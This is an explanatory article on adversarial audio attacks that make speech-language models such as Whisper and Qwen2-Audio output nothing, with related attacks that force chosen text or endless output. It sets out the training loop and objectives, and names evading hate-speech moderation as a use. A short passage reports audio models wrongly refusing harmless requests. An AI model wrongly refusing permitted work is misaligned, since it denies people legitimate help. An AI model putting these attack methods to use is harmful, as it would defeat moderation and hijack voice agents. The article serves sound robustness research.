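# Adversarial audio that makes speech-language models produce no text

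## How speech-language models turn sound into text and stop

Adversarial audio is sound computed to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. A muting attack aims to make the model produce no text, even though the recording contains speech that a person can hear. The targets are speech-language models, which take audio, often with a text instruction, and produce text. They include transcription systems such as OpenAI's Whisper and speech LLMs, which join a speech encoder to a large language model that follows instructions.

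Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a 0.64-second noise-like sound for each of eight Whisper models. When the sound was placed before English audiobook recordings that weren't used to train it, more than 97% of them produced no transcript. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech, which required a longer sound. Both attacks make the model select its end token, a special vocabulary item that stops its output.

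### Whisper, from samples to tokens

Digital audio is a list of pressure values. Whisper uses 16,000 of them per second, so a sentence that takes six seconds to read aloud becomes 96,000 numbers. The software converts these into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, uses 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart and 80 frequency bands spaced on the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch. With one column per window, the grid has 100 columns for each second of audio. Whisper always processes a 30-second segment, and the software pads shorter recordings with silence, so the grid has 3,000 columns however long the sentence is.

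Next, two small convolution layers in the encoder reduce the 3,000 columns to 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. A Transformer (a network whose layers let each position draw on all the others) then converts these into 1,500 vectors. Each vector can therefore carry information from anywhere in the window. A noise in the first half-second can change how the encoder represents a word spoken five seconds in, even though the samples of that word are unchanged.

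A second Transformer, the decoder, writes the text. Its vocabulary has about 52,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, with some special items that correspond to no sound. At step m the decoder computes, for every token y in the vocabulary, the probability

P(yₘ = y | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

where x is the audio and the other terms are the tokens already in place. Under greedy search, the simplest way of decoding, the most probable token wins, joins the sequence and becomes part of the input to the next step (beam search keeps several candidate texts alive instead). The loop runs until the end token wins. Radford and colleagues call it an end-of-transcript token, while Raina and colleagues use the name end-of-text; its role is the same.

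The decoder starts from a marker that opens the transcript, followed by a token for the language, one of 99, and a token for the task, either transcription or translation into English. A further token can switch off time stamps. The English-only versions of Whisper, as Raina and colleagues set them up, need only the opening marker. If the end token is the most probable token at the first position after these starting tokens, the transcript is empty. The attacker's only training objective is to make the end token the most probable one at that position.

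Nothing in this loop checks the words against the audio. The decoder can stop with 25 seconds of clear speech untranscribed, because it learned when to stop only from examples in which the end token was one more item to predict after the last word. Whisper processes longer files one window at a time. This limits the reach of a prepended sound, which in an hour-long recording lies only in the first window.

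### Why the model may stop before the first word

An empty transcript is often correct, because people pause and microphones stay on in empty rooms. Radford and colleagues kept some of the segments without speech in Whisper's training data and trained the model to predict a no-speech token for them in place of the language token. When the user sets the language and task in advance, as Raina and colleagues do, decoding starts after that position, and the model can output an empty transcript only by choosing the end token first. Banning that choice would make the model output text even when the audio is silent.

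According to its documentation, Hugging Face's widely used implementation of Whisper suppresses both the blank token and the end token at the start of sampling by default. While that setting is active, no sound can make the model produce the end token first. Raina and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the end token comes first, so the decoding in their tests must have allowed it. The setting guarantees only one other token before the end token, so a model could still write a stray word and stop.

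### Speech LLMs

Whisper performs a fixed list of tasks. A speech LLM takes its task from an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to transcribe the speech or to name the speaker's gender. Ma and colleagues describe the common design. A speech encoder turns the recording x into a sequence of vectors, Enc(x). A connecting module shortens that sequence and maps it into the space of vectors that the language model uses for text. The language model then looks for the output y that maximises

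P(y | Enc(x), prompt).

The language model receives the recording as a sequence of extra input positions alongside the words of the prompt. It ends its answer by selecting an end token, as it would end any other answer. The design sets no minimum length for the answer.

Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, started Qwen2-Audio's encoder from the weights of Whisper large-v3, which uses 128 frequency bands where the original Whisper models use 80. A pooling layer then merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, so that each covers about 40 milliseconds, and passes the result to the language model Qwen-7B. Qwen-7B has about seven billion parameters, and the whole system has 8.2 billion. Users can give instructions by voice or in writing, and the voice-chat mode requires no written instruction. Because the model is designed to follow spoken instructions, it is less surprising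 that engineered sound can steer it too.

Granite-Speech 3.3, described in *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), uses a different encoder from Whisper's. It is a stack of 10 Conformer blocks, which add convolution to the Transformer's attention. Its attention works within four-second blocks, whereas Whisper's spans the whole window, so a sound at the start has little direct effect on the encoding of speech ten seconds later. The language model still takes in the entire sequence. A Q-former, a small Transformer with three learned query vectors, connects the encoder to the language model and condenses every 15 encoder vectors into three. One second of sound therefore reaches the language model as 10 vectors, compared with 25 in Qwen2-Audio and 50 at the output of Whisper's encoder. Ma and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter version 3.2, for which they report the same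 number of encoder layers and the same connecting module.

IBM built Granite-Speech for a narrower job than Qwen2-Audio. When the prompt contains audio, it uses small add-on weights called LoRA adapters to transcribe English speech or translate it into other languages. To answer a spoken question, the system passes the transcript to the plain text model in a second step. If the transcript is empty, the text model has no question to answer.

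### Recognisers that follow the audio frame by frame

Two older designs that are still common tie their output much more closely to the audio. A recogniser built on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assigns a character or a blank to every audio frame, then merges repeats and removes blanks to produce the transcript. It finishes when the frames run out, and given the audio, its choice at one frame does not depend on its choices at the others. A transducer adds a network that takes the text so far as input. At each frame, it either writes a token or emits a blank and moves on to the next frame. It also has to go through every frame before it can finish.

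To silence either kind of model that uses a blank symbol, a sound would have to make the blank score highest at every frame of the speech that follows. With Whisper or a speech LLM, the sound only has to make the model choose the end token at one step. Granite-Speech counts as a speech LLM even though Saon and colleagues trained its encoder with CTC, because its language model generates the text and stops at the end token.

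### Adversarial examples, universal segments and white-box access

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), a study of several attacks on speech recognisers, gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. It is an input x, for which a model f gives the correct output, plus a change δ that makes the output wrong: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The change must be small enough that a person does not notice it or at least finds it innocuous, and an upper limit on the size of δ usually serves as a proxy for this. An attack is untargeted if any error will do and targeted if the attacker wants one particular output. Muting is targeted because the attacker wants the empty output.

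The formula describes an additive attack, which mixes the adversarial sound into the speech. Most additive attacks need the two signals to line up precisely, which is hard when someone is speaking live. A prepended attack puts a short adversarial segment a before the recording x and leaves the speech samples unchanged. In the papers, a ⊕ x denotes the joined signal. The attacker must play the segment before the speech starts but doesn't need to time it any more precisely than that.

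A segment is universal if one fixed sound is meant to work on any recording. An attack that prepends a segment to live speech almost has to use a universal one because, as Raina and colleagues point out, the segment must play before the speech exists, and computing one takes time. Universality also makes the results more surprising. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) says that Whisper is robust to background noise, accents and speaking styles because of the scale and variety of its training data, 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Raina and colleagues partly confirmed this when they prepended random audio instead of the learned segment, and the models transcribed the speech as if nothing had been added. Robustness to the noise found in ordinary recordings evidently gives little protection against a sound chosen by an optimiser.

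That search requires white-box access, which lets the attacker compute gradients through the model's weights to find how each sample of the segment should change to make the end token more probable. Ma and colleagues also assume that, when the segment is used, the attacker controls only the audio and cannot see inside the deployed system or alter its prompt. Both assumptions can hold if the deployed system runs a model with public weights, because the attacker can learn the segment on a private copy. OpenAI, Alibaba and IBM have all released the weights of the models in question. If a system's weights are secret, the attacker has to rely on a segment learned on another model, which may not work on this one.

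According to Raina and colleagues, the first attacks came in 2017, when Gong and Poellabauer, and separately Cisse and colleagues, used gradients to alter recordings so that speech recognisers made more errors. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner, Yuan and colleagues and others made recognisers output sentences the attacker chose, such as a command to open a malicious website. These attacks required a separate computation for each recording. In 2019 Neekhara and colleagues found a single "universal" perturbation that worked on many recordings, although it had to cover the whole utterance. In 2020 Li and colleagues used a pulse of less than a second, which made the timing less strict. Lu and colleagues extended targeted universal attacks in 2021 to CTC models, transducers and an early encoder-decoder recogniser. In 2023 Olivier and Raj added signals to recordings that made Whisper transcribe them wrongly.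 Raina and colleagues say that nobody before them had tried to produce an empty transcript.

### What a muting sound could be used for

Raina and colleagues name two uses for this kind of audio, and the hostile one is to evade automatic moderation. A platform that screens audio or video for hate speech may transcribe it and check the text. If the transcript is empty, the system has nothing to check, though people can still hear the speech. Ma and colleagues raise the same concern about speech LLMs.

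The other use is privacy. Someone who intercepts speech recordings on a network may rely on automatic transcription to extract private information, and a muting segment at the start of each recording would jam that transcription. This use is less reliable than the first because a person protecting a recording does not know who will intercept it or with what software, whereas a person uploading a video faces one platform and may be able to guess which public model it runs. The choice of software matters because Raina and colleagues describe their segments as specific to the Whisper model they were learned on. An eavesdropper who listens to the recording can also still hear the speech.

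## What counts as silencing a model

Both uses depend on an empty transcript, because an inaccurate one may still contain the slur that a moderation filter screens for or the name that an eavesdropper wants. Studies of muting therefore count empty outputs directly and use error rates only as a supplement.

### Muted share and average output length

Raina and colleagues measure an attack by its muted share, the percentage of test recordings for which the model chooses the end token before any word. For J recordings,

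∅ = (100% / J) · Σⱼ 1[ỹ₁⁽ʲ⁾ = end token],

where ỹ₁⁽ʲ⁾ is the first token that the model writes for recording j with the adversarial segment in front. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. They also report the average output length,

asl = (1/J) · Σⱼ len(ỹ⁽ʲ⁾),

where len is the number of words in the output.

Empty outputs add nothing to the total word count, so dividing the average output length (asl) by the share of recordings that escaped muting gives the average length of the outputs that contain words. Whisper medium, for example, wrote nothing for 97.8% of recordings and had an average output length of 0.56 words across all of them. Dividing 0.56 by the remaining 2.2% gives about 25 words per unmuted recording, which agrees with the figure that Raina and colleagues report.

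The end token can count as "first" in the definition even when a time stamp precedes it. Raina and colleagues learned their sounds with time stamps switched off but tested them in Whisper's default mode, in which the model always writes the time stamp 0.0 before any text. In their tests, the end token therefore came right after the time stamp. The Hugging Face default requires one other token before the end token, but the time stamp could meet that requirement, so the default may not prevent an empty transcript.

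Whisper's software can also return an empty transcript when its speech detector finds no speech in a segment. Raina and colleagues checked for this, and the detector did not classify any attacked recording as having no speech. The transcripts were empty because the decoder output the end token.

For speech LLMs, Ma and colleagues also count an output as muted if it consists only of blank characters, such as spaces and line breaks. They found that this gives similar results to the stricter rule. Before scoring, they remove stock phrases such as "The original content of this audio is:". If a model wrote only that phrase, the scored output would be empty even though the user had received text. They do not report how often this happened.

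### Why a word error rate of 100% does not prove muting

Word error rate is the number of words a system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The table applies it to five possible outputs for the ten-word sentence "the ship left the harbour before dawn with no lights".

| Output | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Word error rate | Muted |
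|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | yes |
| "please add milk and two loaves to my shopping list" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | no |
| "I cannot answer this question" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | no |
| The correct sentence, written twice | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | no |
| "the ship left the harbour" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% | no |

An empty output always has a word error rate of 100%, but a wrong sentence, a refusal or a repetition that contains every word correctly can also score 100%. Counting each type of error separately distinguishes them, because only an empty output produces ten deletions and no other errors on a ten-word reference transcript.

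The same problem appears in real results. Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, without any attack, and measured a word error rate of 89.2%. The model had mostly followed the instruction, but the scoring compared its French with an English transcript.

Average output length can mislead too. With a 1.6-second sound and beam search, Granite-Speech wrote an average of 17.5 words per recording, almost as many as the 17.8 it wrote without the attack. Its word error rate was 69.4%, which suggests severe damage, but only 17.3% of the outputs were empty. With a 3.2-second sound, 46.0% of the outputs were empty, but the average was still 16.2 words because those that contained words averaged about 30. Ma and colleagues observed that the model sometimes invented and repeated phrases when the sound failed to mute it.

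### What Whisper writes when muting fails

Raina and colleagues examined the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings that their adversarial sounds had not fully muted. They compared each model's transcript of the attacked audio with its transcript of the original audio, so Whisper's ordinary recognition mistakes do not count as errors. Deletions made up 85.4 percentage points of the 88.4% word error rate for Whisper tiny, and 43.8 points of the 50.8% rate for Whisper medium.

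Deletions, where the model left a word out, accounted for at least 86% of the errors in all eight models. Substitutions, where it wrote a different word, contributed at most 8.6 points, in the English-only small model (small.en), and insertions at most 2.7. The published components fall short of the totals by up to 1.8 points, which does not change the pattern.

These percentages are based on few recordings. Of the 2,939 in the test set, about 12 were not fully muted with tiny and about 65 with medium. These recordings were also long. For the ones not fully muted with tiny, its transcripts averaged 74.6 words without the attack and 11.0 with it. For the others, its transcripts averaged 17.8 words without the attack.

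A deletion count doesn't show which words are missing, so a transcript that stops early can have the same count as one that starts late. These recordings average 74.6 words, or about 26 seconds at the test set's average pace of about 2.9 words per second, so some probably run past Whisper's 30-second window. The words left in their transcripts may come from a second window that the adversarial sound does not reach. This explanation is less likely for the medium model, whose escaped recordings average 43.2 words, or about 15 seconds.

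### Truncation and the partial-suppression objective

A truncated output contains some of the speech and then stops too early. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, made this the goal of an attack on two English-only Whisper models, tiny.en and small.en. They reasoned that a less strict goal might allow a shorter and quieter sound, and they also tested changes in length and loudness, use on the other model, and filters as a defence. For complete muting, they maximised the probability of the end token at the first position, as Raina and colleagues had done. Their partial-suppression objective extends this to several positions:

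maximise over a: Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ₌₁…Tᵢ log P(yₜ = end token | a ⊕ xᵢ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with Tᵢ = min(δ, |yᵢ|).

Here, a is the adversarial segment, xᵢ is a training recording, and |yᵢ| is the length of its transcript in tokens. The number δ sets how many early positions count. When δ = 1, the formula becomes the objective for complete muting. Wong and Shen do not give the value of δ they used.

The objective averages the end token's log-probability over the first few positions, so it does not directly maximise the chance that the model stops within them. Suppose that two positions count. If a sound gives the end token a probability of 0.01 at the first position and 0.99 at the second, a sampling model stops within two tokens 99% of the time. If a second sound gives it 0.5 at both, the model stops within two tokens only 75% of the time. But the average log-probability is −2.3 for the first sound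 and −0.7 for the second, so the less reliable sound scores higher. A very low probability at any one position lowers the average sharply, which pushes the optimiser towards making the end token likely at the first position as well.

Wong and Shen trained and tested on recordings of TED talks, with an amplitude limit of 0.005. When they used each sound on the model it was learned on, they obtained these results:

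| Model | Objective | Muted share | Average output length | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | no attack | 0% | about 123 | 36.3% |
| tiny.en | complete muting | 80.4% | 22.4 | 100% |
| tiny.en | partial suppression | 97.9% | 2.3 | 99.9% |
| small.en | no attack | 0% | about 123 | 34.4% |
| small.en | complete muting | 94.8% | 7 | 100% |
| small.en | partial suppression | 22.5% | 69 | 66.5% |

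The lengths are probably in characters, since Raina and colleagues give an average of 24.4 words for their own TED test recordings.

On tiny.en, the partial objective produced more empty transcripts than the objective designed for complete muting. It seems to have caused little truncation, since the few outputs with text averaged about 110 units, close to the normal length, although they may have come from longer recordings. On small.en, the outputs with text averaged 89 units, which looks more like truncation. But Wong and Shen report that training with the partial objective did not converge on small.en, so this result is weak evidence of what the objective can do.

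The advantage on tiny.en may also depend on the sound's duration. Wong and Shen state that they used 0.64-second segments (10,240 samples) in this comparison, but the complete-muting figures match their appendix results for 0.4 seconds. In the appendix results for 0.64 seconds at the same amplitude limit, complete muting silenced every tiny.en recording, while partial suppression silenced 96.4%. Most of the results come from a single training run, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

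Wong and Shen's summary comparison of the two objectives appears to contain errors. For partial suppression, it lists no muted recordings on tiny.en, an average length of 1.81 and a word error rate of 54.5%. Outputs that short would omit nearly every word, so the error rate should be close to 100%. For small.en, it lists a muted share of 99.5% and an average length of 123.49, which would require the non-empty outputs to average about 24,700 units. Swapping the muted shares and error rates between the two models would remove both contradictions, but Wong and Shen give no correction. The results in the table above are safer to use.

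### Refusals and wrong text

A speech LLM that refuses a request writes a sentence before its end token, so it isn't muted under either definition, though the refusal helps the user no more than an empty output would. Refusals also happen without an attack. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio models on speech that sounds harmful by itself but is harmless given the background sounds, such as those of an emergency response. Qwen2-Audio wrongly refused 17.8% of these recordings, the lowest rate of the 12, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 66.2%. Anyone who tests muting on hateful or threatening speech therefore has to read the outputs, because a missing answer could be a refusal.

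An attack can also make the model write the wrong text. Ma and colleagues trained a sound that made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when the prompt asked for a French translation. A language detector gave French an average probability of 80.8% in the model's outputs without the sound, and gave English about 96% with it. The word error rate against the English transcript was 6.3% or 7.2%, depending on how they trained the sound, compared with 5.2% for an ordinary transcription request. Because this attack succeeded by producing a good transcript, a low word error rate does not prove that a model is safe from manipulation.

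The text can even be unrelated to any speech. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-Audio two or four seconds of optimised noise with an empty prompt. The model wrote the exact sentence they had chosen, such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events", in all ten sampled runs for each of 12 settings.

They also added noise to speech to spoil its transcription. They optimized the noise to push the output of the model's audio encoder as far as possible from its normal values. At an amplitude limit of 0.01, the word error rate relative to the clean transcript was 28%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. They defined success for this attack by perplexity, which rises when the model assigns low probability to its own output. That measure could miss muting, because a muted model may assign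 very high probability to its end token.

### Output that does not stop

An attacker can also lower the end token's probability so that the model keeps writing. In *SlothSpeech*, Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023) did this to the speech recognisers Whisper, Speech2Text and Speech2Text2. Their aim was to waste the operator's computing power, so they measured how many tokens the models wrote and how long they took.

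In *Never Stop Speaking* (August 2026), Cheng, Xiang and colleagues extended the idea to three newer models: LFM2.5-Audio (1.5 billion parameters), Fun-Audio-Chat (8 billion) and Qwen2-Audio. They add noise only to the parts of a recording that contain a voice. They compute the noise separately for each recording, so the method can't be used on live speech. The amplitude limit is 0.0001, compared with 0.02 for the sounds prepended in the Whisper attack.

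The optimiser minimises the sum of four terms:

- The end-token term lowers the token's raw score, or logit, wherever that score is above zero. Its weight is 4·exp(4t/N) at step t of N, so late steps, where the model would normally stop, count most.
- The top-token term raises the scores of the three leading tokens at each step, which makes the end token less competitive.
- The length term is (N_max − E[L])² / N_max, where N_max is the maximum length and E[L] is an estimate of the expected length. To obtain the estimate, Cheng and colleagues convert each end-token score zₜ into a stopping probability pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−zₜ)) and compute E[L] = Σₜ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁)…(1 − pₜ₋₁).
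- The meaning term penalises any difference between the speech encoder's features for the original and the altered recording.

The stopping probability in the length term is an approximation, because the model's real probability for the end token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The end-token term matters most to the success rate, which fell from 84% to 12% when Cheng and colleagues removed it.

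An attack counted as successful if the output reached 1,024 tokens, the limit at which generation was cut off. The tests used 100 recordings from each of two datasets, with both greedy search and top-k sampling, in which the model draws at random from the k most probable tokens.

| Model | Decoding | Average tokens, clean audio | Average tokens, attack | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | top-k sampling | 198 | 942 | 87% |
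| LFM2.5-Audio | greedy search | 163 | 928 | 86% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | top-k sampling | 214 | 920 | 84% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | greedy search | 187 | 905 | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio | top-k sampling | 187 | 913 | 83% |
| Qwen2-Audio | greedy search | 182 | 934 | 85% |

Random noise barely changed the output lengths. The attack gave similar results under both decoding methods, which shows that it does not depend on chance in sampling. Greedy search continues only while at least one other token is more probable than the end token, and top-k sampling cannot select the end token while it is outside the top k.

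Calling these outputs "endless" is an extrapolation, since nobody let them run past 1,024 tokens. Much of the extra output is also not text. Cheng and colleagues found that the attacked models' spoken answers contained long silences, while the accompanying text stayed close to the normal answer. That description doesn't fit Qwen2-Audio, which generates only text, and the paper does not show what its extra tokens contained.

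## How the silencing sound is learned and why it works

Cheng and colleagues lower the end token's probability at every step of a long answer. A muting attack raises that probability only at the first step, so its objective needs one term instead of their four.

### The objective

For one recording x, the attacker looks for the adversarial segment a that maximises

P(y₁ = end token | a ⊕ x, y₀),

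where y₀ stands for the starting tokens that set the language and the task. A universal segment also has to work on speech that nobody has spoken yet. Raina and colleagues therefore take a training set of J recordings and maximise the product of the probabilities:

maximise over a: ∏ⱼ₌₁…J P(y₁ = end token | a ⊕ xⱼ, y₀), with |aₜ| ≤ ε for every sample t.

The amplitude limit ε is 0.02 in the main experiments. The training set has 2,864 recordings, and the product of that many probabilities is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. If each probability were 0.7, the product would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁴. The software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This sum rises whenever the product does, so the same segment maximises both.

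The table compares three imaginary segments on three training recordings.

| Segment | End-token probabilities | Product | Sum of logarithms | Muted under greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0098 | −4.63 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.343 | −1.07 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.064 | −2.75 | perhaps none |

Segment B scores higher than segment A because almost all of A's −4.63 comes from its one failure. The objective therefore favours a segment that works moderately well on every recording over one that works perfectly on most. The muted share gives the same ranking here because greedy search always picks a token with a probability above 0.5. Segment C shows that the two rankings can differ. It scores higher than A but would mute nothing if some other token had a probability of 0.5 on each recording.

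The logarithm also determines how much each recording influences the search. If the end token has probability p on a recording, the slope of log p with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p. With segment A, the slope is 0.01 for each of the two muted recordings and 0.99 for the third, so, other things being equal, nearly all of the next change to the segment comes from the third recording, which still produces text.

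Ma and colleagues use the same objective for speech LLMs, with a written prompt in place of Whisper's starting tokens. During training the prompt was always "Transcribe the speech."

### The training loop

With white-box access to the model, training repeats a short cycle:

1. Before the first cycle, the software fills the segment with random values.
2. It takes a batch of training recordings (16 for most of the Whisper models) and places the current segment in front of each one.
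3. It runs the model as far as the first output position and reads off the end token's probability. The model doesn't have to write any text, because the objective covers only that position.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the negative sum of the logarithms, with respect to the segment's samples. The model's weights stay frozen and the speech stays as recorded.
5. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each sample of the segment a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss.
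6. The software clamps the result to the amplitude limit. A sample that has reached 0.027 goes back to 0.02, and one at −0.031 goes back to −0.02.

Each update uses the next batch of recordings. With the tiny model, one pass through the 2,864 recordings takes 179 updates, and Raina and colleagues made 40 passes, or 7,160 updates. Larger models needed more passes. The learning rate was 0.001, a twentieth of the amplitude limit. AdamW typically changes a value by about the learning rate at each update, so a sample can go from zero to the limit in roughly 20 updates, and the clamp matters from early in training.

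The strength of the learned segment depends on the random values that training starts from. Raina and colleagues had to train from two different starts to find a strong enough segment for the base model, and from three for base.en, so the search can evidently end with a weak one. The success rates for these two models are therefore for the best of several attempts. An attacker needs only one strong segment, but a single run may do worse.

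Ma and colleagues ran the loop on batches of eight recordings for 80 passes. For Qwen2-Audio, the gradient passes back through the language model, the pooling layer and the speech encoder to reach the 51,200 samples of a 3.2-second segment. Their main experiments set no amplitude limit, so they skipped step 6. When they did set one, they cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 to keep the optimisation stable.

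### Few learned values, many recordings

A model overfits when it does well on its training data by exploiting details that other data lack. Raina and colleagues argue that a muting segment does not risk this because it has only 10,240 learned values, while the networks that usually overfit have millions. They also observed that more training only made the segments stronger, and that the segments muted at least 97.8% of recordings from a separate test set.

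One fixed set of values has to work in front of every training recording, so details specific to one recording are useless. This matters at least as much as the small number of values, which can't be the whole explanation. There are still about 3.6 values per training recording, and Wong and Shen, who trained on only 500 recordings, had about 20. Yet their 0.64-second segments muted more than 95% of the test recordings on both of their models.

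A sound trained on only one recording is under no pressure to work on others, and it rarely does. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, picked five recordings at random and trained a separate sound for each to produce an empty transcript when mixed into the speech. On average, these sounds muted 0.7% of other recordings in the clean part of the LibriSpeech test set and 2.7% in the harder part. A sound trained in the same way on the full training set muted more than 99% of the recordings in both parts.

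Raina and colleagues' segments also worked when the decoder's input changed. They trained the segments with time stamps switched off and tested them with time stamps on. The last token before the decisive step was the one that switches time stamps off in training, and the time stamp 0.0 in testing. The audio and the encoder's output were the same in both cases, but in testing the decoder reached that step with a history not used in training. The segments' effect therefore does not depend on one exact sequence of starting tokens. Training without time stamps even gave stronger segments for the multilingual models, though Raina and colleagues do not explain why.

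### Three recognisers with the same encoder

Lu and colleagues used the empty transcript as one of their targets three years before Raina and colleagues presented muting as an objective that nobody had considered. Lu's group was studying whether one sound could make a recogniser write the same chosen text for any recording. They also introduced the prepended form of the attack.

The three recognisers tested were small, with about nine or ten million parameters each. All three had an encoder made of 16 Conformer blocks, but they produced text in different ways. One was an attention model, which works much like Whisper. At each step, its decoder weighs all of the encoder's output and produces a token, stopping when it produces the end token. The other two, a transducer and a CTC model, go through the audio frame by frame.

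Lu and colleagues trained the four-second sounds on the same 281,241 recordings used to train the recognisers. In most experiments they set the amplitude limit at full volume, because they were not trying to hide the sounds. For the attention model with an empty target, their loss reduces to the negative log probability of the end token at the first position, the same quantity that Raina and colleagues later minimised for Whisper. The CTC model has to output a blank at every frame to produce no text, so its loss sums a term for each frame.

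The table gives the percentage of recordings in the clean test set for which each recogniser wrote exactly the target text.

| Recogniser | Empty target, prepended | Empty target, additive | "thank you", prepended | "thank you", additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Transducer | 41.2% | 14.7% | 35.7% | 1.9% |
| CTC model | 1.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

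Silencing the attention model also took the quietest sound. The prepended sound that muted it peaked about 31 decibels below the speech's peak, or at roughly 3% of its amplitude, although the optimisation allowed full volume. The additive sounds for the transducer and the CTC model peaked at about twice the amplitude of the speech and still usually failed. The prepended attack on the transducer became less effective when the volume limit was lowered. Its success rate fell from 41.2% to 28.6% with a limit of about an eighth of full volume, and to 3.3% with a limit of about a sixteenth.

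In a control experiment, four seconds of pure silence before each clean test recording raised the attention model's word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9% and the transducer's from 2.6% to 4.5%, but did not change the CTC model's rate of 3.6%. The attention model is therefore sensitive to anything unusual at the start of a recording, but silence alone fell far short of muting it.

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which they call "the culprit". Their evidence is a map of the attention model's weights for one attacked recording. The decoder put its weight on the opening frames, where the sound was, wrote the target and the end token, and never moved on to the rest of the speech. One map is weak evidence, but the comparison between the recognisers supports this explanation, because a model that has to pass through every frame can't skip the speech like this.

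The transducer's behavior is harder to explain. Success dropped sharply for recordings longer than four seconds when the sound was mixed into the speech, because the later frames contained only clean speech, but it was nearly the same at all lengths when the sound was prepended. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepended sound drives the decoder's recurrent network into a bad state. That explanation fits the "thank you" target better than the empty one, because a standard transducer's recurrent network changes state only when it receives a new token, so it stays in its starting state until the model produces text. The encoder may instead be carrying the sound's effect forward. Training may also have included few examples where the model had to start transcribing mid-sentence with no earlier text, making it less likely to do so.

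The CTC model resists only attacks that aim for a particular text. When Lu and colleagues optimised an additive sound just to cause errors, the CTC model had the highest word error rate on the clean test set, at 106.1%, compared with 87.5% for the transducer and 76.0% for the attention model.

They also tried longer targets on the attention model, with prepended sounds:

| Target text | Success, clean test set | Success, harder test set |
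|---|---|---|
| empty | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| "hello" | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| "thank you" | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| "to be or not to be" | 66.9% | 71.8% |

Extending the last target with "that is the question" cut success to about 2%, and a sentence about Sisyphus of more than 20 words never appeared. The model must choose the right token many times in a row to produce a long target, but only once to produce an empty transcript. The empty transcript was also the target that the optimiser could reach with the quietest sound.

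### Silence does not explain the effect

Whisper often writes text when given real silence, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the segment makes the model treat the recording as silent. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested three large OpenAI models on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds without speech. All three models wrote something for every clip, though sometimes only a full stop. On the 42 clips of room tone, large-v2 wrote actual words for 85.7%, large-v3 for 61.9% and the faster turbo version for 59.5%.

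These models are larger than the ones Raina and colleagues muted. The 100% figure needs caution, because a setting that forbids the end token at the first position, like the Hugging Face default, would produce it automatically. In the same tests, two versions of Whisper that another group had retrained on Malay did return empty transcripts, one of them for 83% of the silent clips, so the test software did not forbid empty output for every model. It may still have done so for some, since this setting can differ between models. The percentages for actual words are more reliable, because a model forced to produce one token could still have stopped after it.

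Whisper's decoder contains information about the absence of speech, but this does not reliably stop the model from producing text. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on the internal states of large-v3's decoder. In layers 10 to 28, the classifiers separated speech from other sounds without error, even though the test focused on non-speech sounds that the model had transcribed as coherent words.

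Whisper's own speech detector also found speech in all the attacked recordings. Arbitrary noise at the start does not have the same silencing effect. When Wong and Shen prepended random segments at 13 amplitude limits, up to full volume, neither of their two models produced an empty transcript, and transcript length hardly changed. The optimiser finds a sound that affects whether the model chooses the end token, which neither silence nor ordinary noise does reliably.

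### How sharply the output switches

The same training method can also trigger other behaviours. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) set Whisper medium to transcribe French speech and learned audio segments that made it translate the speech into English instead. The objective differed only in its target, which was the English text that the model itself produces in translation mode.

They compared three strengths of attack and used a language detector to estimate the probability that each output was English:

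| Amplitude limit | Segment length | Average probability of English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% |
| 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% |

Nearly every output was either entirely English or entirely French, so the 42.9% average does not mean that the outputs mixed the two languages. A stronger segment switched more recordings to English rather than making each output gradually more English.

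This pattern makes sense for a model that writes one token at a time. A small change in the audio can change which of two competing tokens the model chooses, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. After one or two English words, more English is the most likely continuation. Muting is the extreme case because the model stops writing after the end token, so a small increase in that token's probability can be enough to make the model produce no text instead of a full transcript.

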